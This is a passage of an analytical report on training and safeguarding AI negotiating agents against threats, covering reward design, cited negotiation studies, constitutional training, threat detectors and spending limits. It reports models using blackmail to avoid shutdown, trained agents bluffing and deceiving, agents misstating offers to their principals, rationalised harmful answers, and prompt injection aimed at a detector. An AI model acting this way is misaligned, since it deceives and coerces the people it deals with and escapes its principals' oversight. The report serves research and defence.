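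The threat is worth adding only if it wins over more than one in five of the agents that would have refused the bare demand, which here means a success rate above 44%. If a developer trained the agent to bargain harder, so that it gave in to only 10% of bare demands, a threat would be worth adding at any success rate above 28%. Training an agent to resist hard bargaining could therefore make threats more attractive, unless it also made the agent better at refusing them.

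## Which training teaches an agent to give in, and which teaches it to refuse?

Whether an agent refuses threats depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Applying this method to threats in the obvious way teaches the agent to give in. This conclusion is derived from the payoffs in the running example, not from experiments.

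### Why reward can favour giving in

Suppose a developer trains Bob's agent in simulated conversations where a committed threatener demands 100 and does 300 in harm if the agent refuses. The threats arrive whatever the agent does, so giving in gives a reward of −100 and refusing gives −300. If the agent gives in with probability *q*, its average reward is −300 + 200*q*. This rises with *q*, so training pushes *q* towards 1.

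A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), would teach this quickly. It runs the same situation several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the model gives in on one attempt out of eight, the average is −275. The concession scores 175 above the average and each refusal 25 below, so the model becomes more likely to concede. If the model refuses on all eight attempts, they score the same and it learns nothing. But a model that gives in only 1% of the time will still produce a concession in about one group out of 13, so its refusal rate falls slowly at first and then faster.

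Refusing is better for Bob only because it leads to fewer threats later. Training can teach this only if the later benefit counts towards the reward for the refusal that caused it. Suppose one refusal makes a simulated threatener give up for good. If the developer scores each conversation separately, the refusal still counts as a loss of 300, because the benefit comes in other conversations. If the developer instead scores a whole series of possible threats as one episode, giving in loses 100 each time, while refusing the first threat loses 300 once. Refusal then earns more if the series would otherwise have contained at least four threats.

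GRPO can hide the benefit of refusing even when threateners do adapt between conversations. If refusals in one round of training lead to fewer threats in the next, all eight attempts in the next round score better, including any that would have given in. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, which removes the improvement.

Agents also have trouble learning to refuse when threateners respond abruptly. Until *q* falls below the 20% break-even point, refusing slightly more often only raises the agent's losses, so training pushes *q* back up before the agent can learn that refusing stops the threats.

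The agent learns more easily if the number of threats falls gradually as *q* falls. Cutting *q* from 50% to 40% raises the average loss per threat from 200 to 220, so the agent gains if the number of threats falls by more than 9%. When *q* is cut from 100% to 90%, the agent gains only if the number falls by more than 17%.

Even successful training may not last. Suppose a developer produces an agent that gives in only 5% of the time. Opportunists leave it alone, so later training data contains few threats and gives the agent little practice in refusing them. Training on other tasks, such as closing deals or pleasing users, may also make the agent more accommodating. Once it gives in more than 20% of the time, threats become profitable and return. If the developer keeps training on live conversations, that training rewards giving in to the new threats until somebody notices and trains the agent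 to refuse again. Determined threateners speed up the drift because they never leave, and training on every encounter with them rewards concessions.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how an opponent can profit from a learner. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

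In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for this game. An extorter with a factor of 3 makes sure that, over a long game, its average gain above 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. It needs to remember only the previous round. One such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
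|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a player that always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in seven rounds out of 11. The other player averages about 1.9 and the extorter about 3.7, which is 0.9 and 2.7 more than they would get from mutual defection.

A learner that cares only about its own score does best against this extorter by always cooperating, even though any increase in its own score raises the extorter's by three times as much. If the learner always defects, both players score 1 per round. Compared with always cooperating, this lowers the extorter's score by 2.7 and the learner's by only 0.9, which would give an extorter that was also learning a good reason to offer better terms. But this extorter follows a fixed rule, so the learner gains nothing by refusing.

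By the baseline test, the extorter is closer to a greedy proposer in the ultimatum game than to Alice, because a player who rejects its terms gets the payoff from mutual defection and suffers no additional harm. The effect of learning against an opponent that doesn't adapt does carry over to threats. But we can't tell from the mathematics how an LLM agent would respond. It might recognise the pattern and refuse on principle. It can also adapt only within a conversation, unless its developer keeps training it.

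### Training that rewards closing the deal

Negotiation training can produce a similar bias towards agreement without any threats. After their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues trained two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1, learning through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

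The two stages pulled in opposite directions:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the available gain, against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's deal rate when a deal could benefit both sides, against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's rate of selling below its limit when no deal could benefit both sides, against o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

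Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, but reinforcement learning undid this in one of them. In the last row, the seller's bad sales rose from 1 to 26 per 400 negotiations. The 14B seller's bad sales stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, although two models are too few to show that size made the difference.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to the reward. One part of it gave the model its share of the gain when it closed a good deal, and zero when it either walked away or accepted a deal below its own limit. The other parts scored the format of its messages and the consistency of its offers, so a losing deal could still get full marks on them. Closing a deal therefore earned more reward than walking away in many negotiations, and no less in the rest.

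Developers sometimes put the same preference into a model's instructions. *IB-RL* (2026), which trains dialogue agents through reinforcement learning, uses a role prompt to instruct a negotiator that a moderate agreement is better than no deal. The negotiator should end without a deal only after repeated attempts have failed or when the other side's demands leave it essentially nothing. This advice is sensible in that game, where two players divide items that are never worth less than zero, but it would be poor for an agent that can lose money on a deal and worse for one facing threats.

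### Penalties for bad deals

One remedy is to score a bad deal lower than no deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a buyer with a private budget this way. If the budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer three-quarters of the possible gain and scores 0.75. Ending without a deal scores zero. If the seller's cost is $60, no price suits both sides, and a deal scores −1. Offering more than the budget also ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

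In one study, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained as a buyer in about 30,000 practice negotiations against a fixed copy of itself. It first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers until deals recovered. Later it lowered them again, but by then it was persuasive enough to complete about 90% of the possible deals. Its rate of offering more than its budget fell from 10% to 0.1%.

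Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer against sellers with difficult personalities. The table gives the average reward, with GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting for comparison:

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

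The trained buyer did best against every seller. It also outperformed GPT-5.4 as a buyer when the seller was GPT-5.4, a model not used in its training, earning a reward of 0.41 compared with 0.18. One drawback was that the trained buyer completed 75% of its deals with that seller, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

The insulting seller was told to intimidate the buyer with insults and threats, but it had no way to carry out a threat. A buyer that walked away got zero, the same as with a polite seller. When the seller turned insulting, the trained buyer's reward fell by 0.27 and GPT-5.4's by 0.28. The trained buyer came out ahead mostly because it started from a much higher level. So the experiment shows that a better bargainer can stay ahead of a rude opponent, but not that it would refuse one committed to carrying out its threats.

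A penalty for bad deals protects an agent only when it can safely walk away. If such a seller could do harm after a refusal, and that harm lowered the buyer's reward, this kind of training would teach the buyer to pay whenever paying lowered the reward by less than the harm would.

### A minimum standard for agreements

In negotiations over several items, a deal can be poor without breaking any explicit limit. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, adds a minimum standard to the training reward, based on the idea of a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The trainer measures each deal as a fraction of the most the agent could have obtained. A deal at or above a chosen threshold earns its fraction as reward, a deal below it earns a penalty, and walking away earns zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a deal worth 0.3 would score worse than no deal,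 while under the ordinary reward it would score 0.3.

The experiment compared this reward with the ordinary one, using the same 30-billion-parameter model family and a fixed opponent. In a game where players divide three types of item, the agent with the ordinary reward reached a deal in 90% of its negotiations and averaged 0.55 of the maximum. The agent with the threshold reached a deal in 78% and averaged 0.70. If these averages cover only completed deals, as the description suggests, the agent with the threshold still earned slightly more per negotiation when failed negotiations count as zero, about 0.55 compared with 0.50.

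The threshold doesn't clearly explain all the gains. On a second multi-item task, dividing camping supplies, both agents averaged 0.58. The largest improvement, from 0.47 to 0.80, came in bargaining over the prices of Amazon products, where the threshold didn't apply. According to the submission, a willingness to walk away may have carried over from the multi-item tasks, but training on a mixture of tasks could have had this effect in some other way.

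Results on a new task are also mixed. In simulated job interviews, which neither agent had seen in training, the agent with the threshold averaged 0.70 and completed 83% of deals, while the untrained model averaged 0.71 and completed 57%. Training therefore produced more deals of about the same quality.

A fixed threshold doesn't account for what the agent would get elsewhere, for example from a second supplier. A threshold that followed the agent's current walk-away value wouldn't help against threats, because Alice's threat lowers that value and the agent would then pay her.

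A developer could instead score a refusal as if Bob still had what he had before Alice made the threat, so the 300 in harm wouldn't count against refusing. Refusing would then earn zero and paying would earn −100, so the agent would learn to refuse even when trained against threateners that never adapt. This is an inference from the payoffs, and the negotiation studies described here didn't test this scoring method.

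This approach would require someone to label each training message as a threat or a warning, because the agent must still learn to avoid the harm a warning describes. If the agent can't tell the two apart, it will learn a single response to both. In the running example, paying costs 100 and refusing costs 300 only when the message is a warning, so the agent learns to refuse only if more than two-thirds of such messages are threats. The developer would also have to decide how to handle harms that Bob's business couldn't survive, since the agent would learn to disregard those too.

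### Learning from examples

Supervised training avoids the problem of scoring refusals because the model learns to imitate examples of good responses chosen by the developer. The examples can include refusals of threats, even ones that would have scored badly in reinforcement learning. Oesterheld and colleagues also use fine-tuning, but to give an agent a surrogate goal rather than to teach it to refuse.

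The imitation stage in Bergemann and colleagues' study shows that selectivity learned this way can carry over to new opponents. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's negotiations also bargained better against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. For the products the buyer valued least, which left little room for error, imitation raised the 8B buyer's share of the available gain against o3-mini from 1.8% to 31.5%.

But after imitation, the 14B seller became far too selective and missed more than half of the deals that could have benefited both sides. An agent that learned only from examples of firm refusal might make the same mistake and treat an ordinary price increase as a threat. Its training data would also need examples of accepted compromises and heeded warnings, with wording similar enough to the refusal examples that the model couldn't rely on tone alone.

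Human preferences are another source of examples. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) uses a dataset based on them to improve bargaining through both prompts and fine-tuning. Its benchmark has nine settings, including monopoly and deception, and it reports substantial improvements. People's preferences may be a mixed guide to handling threats, though. People reject greedy splits in the ultimatum game more often than they need to, but families and companies also pay ransoms when someone they value is in danger.

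### Opponents that learn too

Deterrence requires threateners to notice that an agent refuses, but Bergemann and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *The Art of Saying No* all trained agents against fixed opponents. There are good technical reasons to fix the opponent. If both sides learn, a strategy that worked earlier may stop working, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. The two sides can also settle into odd habits that work only with each other. But a fixed threatener keeps threatening however often the agent refuses, so the agent can't learn from this training that refusal deters threats.

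In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a buyer and a seller together. The sellers became aggressive and took more of the gain, so the two sides didn't converge on an even split. Total welfare also fell. Welfare in their game depends only on whether a deal happens, so the loss came from failed negotiations. Training against an opponent that is also learning therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, even in ordinary trade.

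Training for profit made their agents stronger bargainers but less honest. The untrained models were already misleading. When one side knew both parties' limits, a judge model rated that side's honesty at about 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. These deceptions didn't earn the untrained models better deals. Liu and colleagues' buyer similarly said it could go no higher than $30 for a bottle of cologne, although its budget was $56. A developer who trains Bob's agent only on profit could therefore end up with an agent that bluffs and threatens others.

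If Alice and Bob's agent learn together, the result may depend on which learns faster. Let *x* be the probability that Alice makes a committed threat and *q* the probability that the agent gives in. In a standard model of learning, the replicator equation, an action becomes more common in proportion to how much better it does than the average. With the running payoffs, the two probabilities change as follows:

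d*q*/d*t* = 200*x* *q*(1 − *q*)

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(125*q* − 25)

The first expression is never negative, because once Alice has made a threat, refusing always leaves the agent worse off than giving in. The agent therefore never becomes firmer. The second expression is negative while *q*, the agent's concession rate, is below 20%, so Alice threatens less and less often. The outcome depends on whether she stops before *q* reaches 20%.

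Solving the equations shows that if the agent starts by giving in 5% of the time, Alice's threats die out only if she starts by threatening in fewer than about 8% of encounters. If she starts above that limit, the agent learns to give in before she learns to stop, and she ends up threatening every time. If she learns ten times as fast as the agent, the limit rises to about 58%. A developer who wants to train refusal through practice should therefore let the simulated threateners adapt much faster than the agent.

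Even when the threats die out, the agent ends up more likely to give in than it was at the start. If both probabilities start at 5%, it gives in about 9% of the time by the end, so any new threateners would start from that higher rate. This model is a simplification, since LLM training involves many more behaviours than these two and each update can change several at once. It also assumes that the agent never receives credit for deterring later threats, though in longer episodes it might.

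None of the negotiation studies described here let opponents carry out a harm, so they don't show whether an agent trained in these ways would refuse threats from people who adapt to it. A direct test would let simulated threateners choose whom to threaten and what to demand, make carrying out a threat hurt the threatener too, and include wordings the agent hadn't seen in training. It would also have to count the threats each agent received, because an agent that refuses 90% of 1,000 threats may be worse off than one that refuses 80% of ten. The simulated threateners could come from the kind of prompt search that Wang and colleagues used to exploit bargaining agents.

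### Teaching an agent to consider how opponents learn

In opponent shaping, a learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its opponent learns next, whereas an ordinary learner treats the opponent's behaviour as given.

Suppose Alice threatens the agent in half of their encounters, and it gives in to half of her threats. It loses an average of 200 per threat, or 100 per encounter. If it gives in to 60% of threats instead and Alice doesn't react, its average loss per encounter falls to 90, so an ordinary learner moves towards giving in more often. But if Alice would respond by threatening in more than 56% of encounters, that loss would rise above 100. A learner that anticipated her response would move towards refusal.

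Training an agent to shape how a simulated threatener learns rewards it for deterring later threats, which ordinary training does not. This works only if the developer can predict how real threateners learn. They may change tactics after a single success, copy someone else's message or ignore the results. An agent trained against one simulated opponent may be badly prepared for threateners who respond differently.

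Shaping can also teach an agent to exploit people. The extorter in the prisoner's dilemma follows a fixed rule that leads a learner to give it more, and an agent rewarded for influencing its opponents' learning might find a similar strategy. A developer who uses shaping to teach refusal would have to check whether the agent has also started making threats.

### Written principles

Developers also train models to follow written descriptions of how they should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A principle about threats in such a document could set a refusal policy for every agent that runs on the model. Developers could also use it to explain exceptions, such as taking a lawful fine seriously, that would be hard to express in a single numerical reward.

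In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied how such training holds up when later rewards conflict with it, though they didn't test threats. Their constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, had rules against causing harm, lying and cheating on evaluations. They also included two easily measured preferences, for certain cheeses and for America.

The training had three stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents that described the rules in its constitution. The researchers then had it produce answers with access to the constitution, removed those that broke the rules, and trained it to imitate the rest. Finally, a judge model rewarded it for following the constitution. After training, the model almost always chose the preferred cheeses and American companies, and it gave fewer harmful answers to harmful requests disguised as maths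 problems. But it didn't improve on every safety test, and some versions took harmful actions slightly more often than before in simulated workplace scenarios.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82% in the model without constitutional training, and had reached 60% in the models with it. But after 120 steps, the models with constitutional training gave harmful answers about as often as the model without it. When the researchers continued to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was 65%.

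The written rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted for about as long. Showing the models the constitution again didn't restore their refusals. When a second experiment rewarded cheating in coding tasks, the models with constitutional training still learned to cheat.

Some effects of the constitutional training remained. After the training that rewarded cheating on code, the constitutional models still cheated less than the original model on a different kind of short writing task. After the training on harmful answers, their rate of lying barely rose compared with the original model's. Earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning, while in another, a small amount of conflicting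 data erased the effects of training on principles.

A principle of refusing threats would face the same kind of conflict if later training rewarded concessions. These results suggest that the principle might delay the agent learning to concede, but not prevent it. However, the evidence concerns harmful answers and cheating in one small model, and may not carry over to threats. The type of training also matters. The researchers deliberately rewarded the forbidden behaviour, whereas ordinary negotiation training might only rarely include threats.

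The constitutional models gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing in their reasoning that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. A rule about threats would leave a lot of room for similar arguments. An agent that had learned to give in could decide that Alice's message was a warning rather than a threat, that her demand was a normal business proposal, or that this case was too serious for the rule to apply.

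Giving reasons for the rules didn't make them much more durable. One constitution had no reasons, another had only the reason that the rules were the model's own, and a third derived them from American interests. The rules gave way at similar rates in all three. None of the reasons concerned a rule's effect on other people's incentives. A developer could give that kind of reason for refusing threats, which is that each concession invites more of them, but we don't know whether the refusal would then last longer.

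The order of training therefore matters, because a developer who teaches refusal first and then trains the agent to close deals may undo the earlier work. Bergemann and colleagues' models lost their selectivity this way. It would be safer to keep examples of threats in every later stage and to test refusal again on the finished model, since that is the model Alice will test. Reading the agent's reasoning can't replace these tests, because an agent that gives in may have a plausible explanation of why the message wasn't a threat.

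## Can rules and limits outside the model enforce refusal?

Training can wear off, and a model that reasons about a rule can talk itself out of applying it. Bob can also add protection around the model. He can give it a written instruction, have a separate program check incoming messages, limit what the agent may agree to, or let Alice inspect his policy before she threatens him. The instruction works only if the model follows it, but a payment system that blocks a transfer will do so even if Alice has persuaded the model to pay.

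### An instruction never to give in

The easiest protection to add is a sentence in the agent's prompt that forbids it to accept terms because of a threat. Bob can write one in a minute, without access to the model's weights. The closest tests of such instructions are bargaining experiments without explicit threats.

Liu tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, with two alternative prompts. The first instructed the agent to complete a private checklist of its duties to the principal before each action, and not to trust instructions in the other side's messages. The second, stricter prompt came from another benchmark. It described the other side as an adversarial stranger and instructed the agent to treat urgency and emotional appeals as tactics. Liu also tested the original prompt with added code that checked binding steps.

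| Set-up | Faithful success | Deals reached | Deals worse than the limit | Steps without required approval | Private facts or limit disclosed | Injected instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30% | 59% | 4% | 12% | 54% | 57% |
| Checklist | 30% | 55% | 3% | 8% | 49% | 20% |
| Strict prompt | 23% | 26% | 3% | 3% | 35% | 10% |
| Code check | 33% | 54% | 0% | 2% | 57% | 35% |

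The strict prompt prevented most unauthorised steps but more than halved the number of deals, and the agent still disclosed private information in about a third of its negotiations. The checklist helped most against injected instructions. Part of that improvement may be chance, since the agent followed only 46% and 47% of the injected instructions when Liu reran the original prompt. Liu also switched off the model's reasoning, so a stronger model might follow either prompt better.

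More specific rules seem to work better. Wang and colleagues took the games in which their optimised opponent had done the most damage, asked each target model to summarise its mistakes, and added the notes to its prompt. Against the same opponent in the game of dividing 100 units, GPT-5.2's average result then rose from a loss of 13.10 to a gain of 9.30. GPT-OSS-120B went from a loss of 25 to a gain of 7, and all six models ended with a gain.

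The best target still averaged less than half of the 20 it would have earned from an even split. The opponent was also using tactics the notes were written to counter. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the notes held up against newly optimised opponents in most settings, but a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair, so Bob would have to keep searching for new weaknesses for as long as Alice did.

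An instruction about threats also requires the model to decide what counts as a threat. A broader rule, such as never changing a price under pressure, would make Bob lose ordinary deals, as the strict prompt did.

### Detecting threats separately

Bob can take that decision away from the negotiating model. A separate detector checks only whether each incoming message contains a threat, and ordinary code then applies a fixed rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a detection step of this kind in their scaffolding for surrogate goals. The detector isn't tasked with reaching a deal, and it doesn't need to see the rest of the negotiation, in which Alice may have spent several messages arguing for a concession.

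A detector that read only the agent's explanations would miss most of the approvals that follow a threat. In Smith and colleagues' review tasks, when a reviewing agent rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and said that it had no bearing on the decision 77% of the time. But the 943 approvals that followed a threat contained only 71 sentences that mentioned the threat or its costs.

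A list of suspicious phrases won't work well either. *AgentTrust* (2026), which is about dangerous actions by AI agents rather than bargaining, distinguishes dangers that have a fixed signature from those that depend on intent. Pattern matching can reliably catch dangers with a fixed signature. For those that depend on intent, a pattern broad enough to catch the attack also blocks legitimate actions, and a narrower one misses the attack. Most threats in negotiation seem to depend on intent. "Pay by Friday or we'll see you in court" may come from a creditor with a valid claim, while Alice could make a threat politely by writing that her advertisements start on Monday and that she wouldn't need them if the shop had closed.

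A language model can apply a more flexible definition, such as the one in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) for labelling negotiations between LLM agents. A message counts as threatening if it implies bad consequences for not complying, uses coercive or ultimatum-like language, and aims to change the other agent's behaviour. The definition excludes neutral explanations of the rules, firm statements of preference and ordinary refusals. In the paper's example, one agent says it will take everything and ruin the outcome for both unless the other leaves it a certain item.

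This definition comes close to distinguishing threats from warnings, but it relies on wording, which doesn't show whether Alice would run the advertisements anyway. A detector needs other evidence, such as contracts, past dealings or records of what the sender has done. In one of Smith and colleagues' tasks, the reviewer could read a log of the other agent's emails to check its claim that it had complained to managers.

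*How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, examines how well models make this distinction. Smith and colleagues cite it as forthcoming in 2026 and say only that it studies how LLM agents reason about threats and offers, so we can't yet get an error rate from it. The paper probably grew out of a project that Hammond advertised in early 2025 on FIG's *ai philosophy* page, which lists openings for part-time research fellows. The project's theory was mostly complete and was based on causal games, which model cause and effect in strategic situations. Hammond wanted help testing it on AI agents.

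### What detection errors cost

A detector can miss a threat, and the agent may then give in. It can also mistake an offer or a warning for a threat, and then Bob loses a fair deal or suffers a harm he could have avoided. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people consider threatening Bob's agent in a year, and that it also receives 800 good offers and 100 genuine warnings. Ten of the 100 people are determined, and each threat has the payoffs of the running example (100 demanded, 300 in harm, 25 to carry out). The agent refuses whenever the detector flags a threat and pays whenever the detector misses one. Bob loses 50 when the agent wrongly refuses an offer, and 200 when it wrongly ignores a warning, because he suffers 300 in harm that he could have prevented for 100.

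| Detector | Threats missed | Offers and warnings wrongly flagged | Loss from threats | Loss from false alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent always pays) | 100% | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Lenient | 25% | 1% | 25,000 | 600 | 25,600 |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% | 2,800 | 3,000 | 5,800 |
| Strict | 2% | 20% | 2,960 | 12,000 | 14,960 |

Only the moderate detector leaves Bob better off than paying every time. Threateners break even when a detector misses 20% of threats. The lenient detector misses more than that, so all 100 threateners still threaten Bob and he suffers most of the harm. The strict detector deters the opportunists but ruins too much ordinary business. The moderate detector would stop being worthwhile if it wrongly flagged more than 12% of offers and warnings.

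These error rates assume nobody tries to fool the detector. If Alice used private tests to find a wording that the moderate detector missed 60% of the time, and others copied it, all 100 would threaten again and Bob's loss from threats would rise to 18,000. The detector also has to read her message, so she could hide instructions in it telling the detector to report that nothing is wrong.

Successful deterrence raises the share of alarms that are false, because fewer real threats arrive. Once the opportunists have gone, the moderate detector flags nine real threats and 45 harmless messages a year, so five out of six alarms are false. Bob could check all 54 messages himself, but he might stop reading them carefully after the first few dozen.

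A better rule than refusing every flagged message would be for the code to remove the threatened consequence and pass on only the demand, so that the agent judges it on its merits. Smith and colleagues' reviewers did something similar when they named a threat and then set it aside. The rule would limit the damage from false alarms, because a good offer that the detector had wrongly flagged could still succeed. In the example, the moderate detector's loss from false alarms would fall from 3,000 to 1,000, and the remaining loss would all come from warnings the agent no longer saw. However, the agent would still give Alice anything it would have conceded without a threat.

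### Limits on what the agent can concede

In his early work on bargaining, Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain from having less power. If a company's representative can't change his instructions, and the other side knows this, pressuring him is pointless. Shops use the same idea when they post signs saying that staff can't open the safe.

An agent's principal can set such limits in layers. In one of Liu's scenarios, a man has received a hospital bill for $5,450. His agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking, must ask him before agreeing to anything between that and $3,600, and may never agree to more. When these limits were written only in the prompt, the 17 models agreed to terms or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations.

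Code can enforce the limits instead. In the earlier table, Liu's code check cut unauthorised steps from 12% to 2% and eliminated deals worse than the principal's limit. Agents lost few deals as a result. Faithful success rose slightly, but this may be due to chance.

A spending limit can also make threats less profitable. If the agent can't pay more than 50, Alice can't get 100 from it, but she still loses 25 whenever she carries out a threat. To break even, she then needs it to give in a third of the time rather than a fifth. With a limit of 25, she needs it to give in half the time, so an agent that gave in to four threats in ten would no longer be worth threatening. The limit must cover total payments over some period, or Alice could ask for 25 four times. A limit also does little against a threat that costs almost nothing to carry out, such as publishing stolen records.

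The limit deters Alice only if she knows about it, but an ordinary seller who learns the most an agent can pay may charge exactly that. Bob can avoid this by keeping his maximum prices secret and publishing a different kind of restriction, for example that his agent can't send money to anyone he hasn't approved.

Payment companies have started to build systems that could enforce such restrictions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are statements of what a user has authorised, cryptographically signed so that others can detect any change. If the user is present, they approve the specific goods and price. If the agent will buy something later without them, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions such as a price limit. Merchants and payment companies can then check a purchase against what the user signed.

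A stranger's demand for money would normally fall outside such a mandate. But Alice could disguise her demand as a purchase that the mandate allows, such as by selling Bob's agent worthless advertising at a price within its limit. A valid signature also doesn't show that the user signed freely, since Alice could threaten Bob himself until he signs a mandate to pay her.

### What a spending limit doesn't stop

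Many concessions don't involve a payment. If Alice demands a customer list or Bob's lowest price, the agent can type it in a message. Liu's code check didn't read the agent's messages, so it had no effect on disclosure. One remedy is to withhold information the agent doesn't need. Liu's benchmark includes a prompt for a "firewall", a separate model that selects which of the principal's notes and documents to pass to the agent. An agent can't disclose a fact it never received, but it often needs to know its price limit to negotiate.

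A threatener can also demand that the agent do nothing. Alice wants Bob out of the local market, so she could demand that his agent let the shop's lease expire. No money changes hands, so a payment system has nothing to block. Demands about meeting times don't involve payments either. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling task, agents told to coerce got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when they were told to negotiate fairly. Some of those agents also used arguments and false claims, and another 44.7% of the runs ended without a meeting, so the result can't be attributed to threats alone. But a spending limit would not have prevented any of the concessions.

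A limit also doesn't remove Alice's ability to do harm. She can instead threaten Bob, who still has the authority to pay. In 64% to 91% of their runs on Smith and colleagues' review tasks, three of the models used tools that could harm a named person.

Inside a company, it may be more effective to limit the agent making the threat than the one receiving it. In one of Smith and colleagues' review tasks, which concerned data protection, the agent seeking approval could file a complaint about the reviewing agent's performance. The researchers consider this poor design and don't think it's especially realistic for high-stakes uses. A company can stop its own agents from filing such complaints, but Bob can't limit Alice in the same way.

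### Asking a person to approve concessions

Requiring Bob's approval stops the agent from giving in on its own, but it also makes Bob the target. He may be easier to frighten than his agent, and if Alice sets a midnight deadline, he may have little time to think.

Bob also depends on what the agent tells him. In up to 27% of negotiations in Liu's benchmark, agents asked the principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered, although the rate was at most 7% for all but one model. Since agents that approve a request after a threat rarely mention the threat, an approval request might describe Alice's demand as a reasonable compromise. Bob should therefore see her original message alongside the agent's summary. Liu's simulated principal answered every question according to fixed rules, so the benchmark doesn't show how a tired or frightened person would decide.

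### A policy that the other side can inspect

Limits deter threats best when threateners can verify them. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described an extreme case, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. A player who switches to a program that always defects gains nothing, because the other program reads the new code and defects too. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate even in a single round.

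Bob could use a similar program against threats. Suppose an honest trade would give him and Alice 20 each. His program reads Alice's and refuses all dealings if hers would threaten a program that pays, and trades otherwise. If Alice submits a program that makes a committed threat, Bob's program refuses and she loses 25. If her program only bluffs, she gets nothing. She does best to submit a program that trades, and Bob can't do better by changing his.

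But the same game has a worse equilibrium. Alice submits a program that makes a committed threat regardless of Bob's code, and Bob submits one that pays. Given her program, Bob loses 100 by paying and 300 by refusing, and Alice has no reason to change because she earns 100. Being able to read each other's code makes both refusal and threats credible, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

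Testing whether two programs are identical is also fragile, because adding a comment or a blank line to one would make the other treat it as hostile. A program could instead run the other to see what it does, but if each waits for the other's result, neither ever finishes.

If Bob runs on a hosted LLM, Alice also can't read the program that decides his response, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers and keep the weights secret. Publishing the weights wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell from reading billions of numbers whether they amount to a policy of refusal. Alice would have to run the model, and its answers can vary. Liu found that repeating a test with the same random seed didn't always give the same result, because the server processes requests in batches. Bob's prompt is also part of the program, and he has good reason to keep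 some of it private.

The limits around the model are much easier to prove. A rule that blocks payments to anyone not on an approved list could be a few lines of ordinary code, which always gives the same answer. If Bob's bank confirms that it applies this rule to every account his agent can use, Alice can tell that threatening the agent won't get her money, even if she knows nothing about the model. For concessions that don't pass through such a check, she can still only test the model.

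### Refusing threats and accepting correction

Teaching an agent to resist pressure might make it harder to control. Suppose Bob tells his agent that he will replace it unless it changes how it handles refunds. His order resembles a threat, because he has announced a bad consequence for the agent in order to change its behaviour. An agent that had learned to ignore consequences created to influence it, as Fiona does in functional decision theory, might ignore Bob too.

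Models sometimes resist their operators without having been trained to refuse threats. Smith and colleagues cite earlier tests in which frontier models in fictional companies used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those tests show that an agent may resist being replaced, but not that learning to refuse threats makes this more likely.

One reply is that the two cases differ in who would be harmed. Refusing threats is meant to protect Bob, and an agent doesn't protect Bob by disobeying him to save itself. A well-written policy would therefore cover threats that outsiders make against the principal's interests, and would give the agent's own survival no weight. But a model trained on thousands of refusals might learn a more general habit of defiance instead of this distinction. A developer could test for this by giving the agent pairs of nearly identically worded messages, one from an outsider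 and one from its principal, and checking whether refusal training makes it less obedient to the principal.

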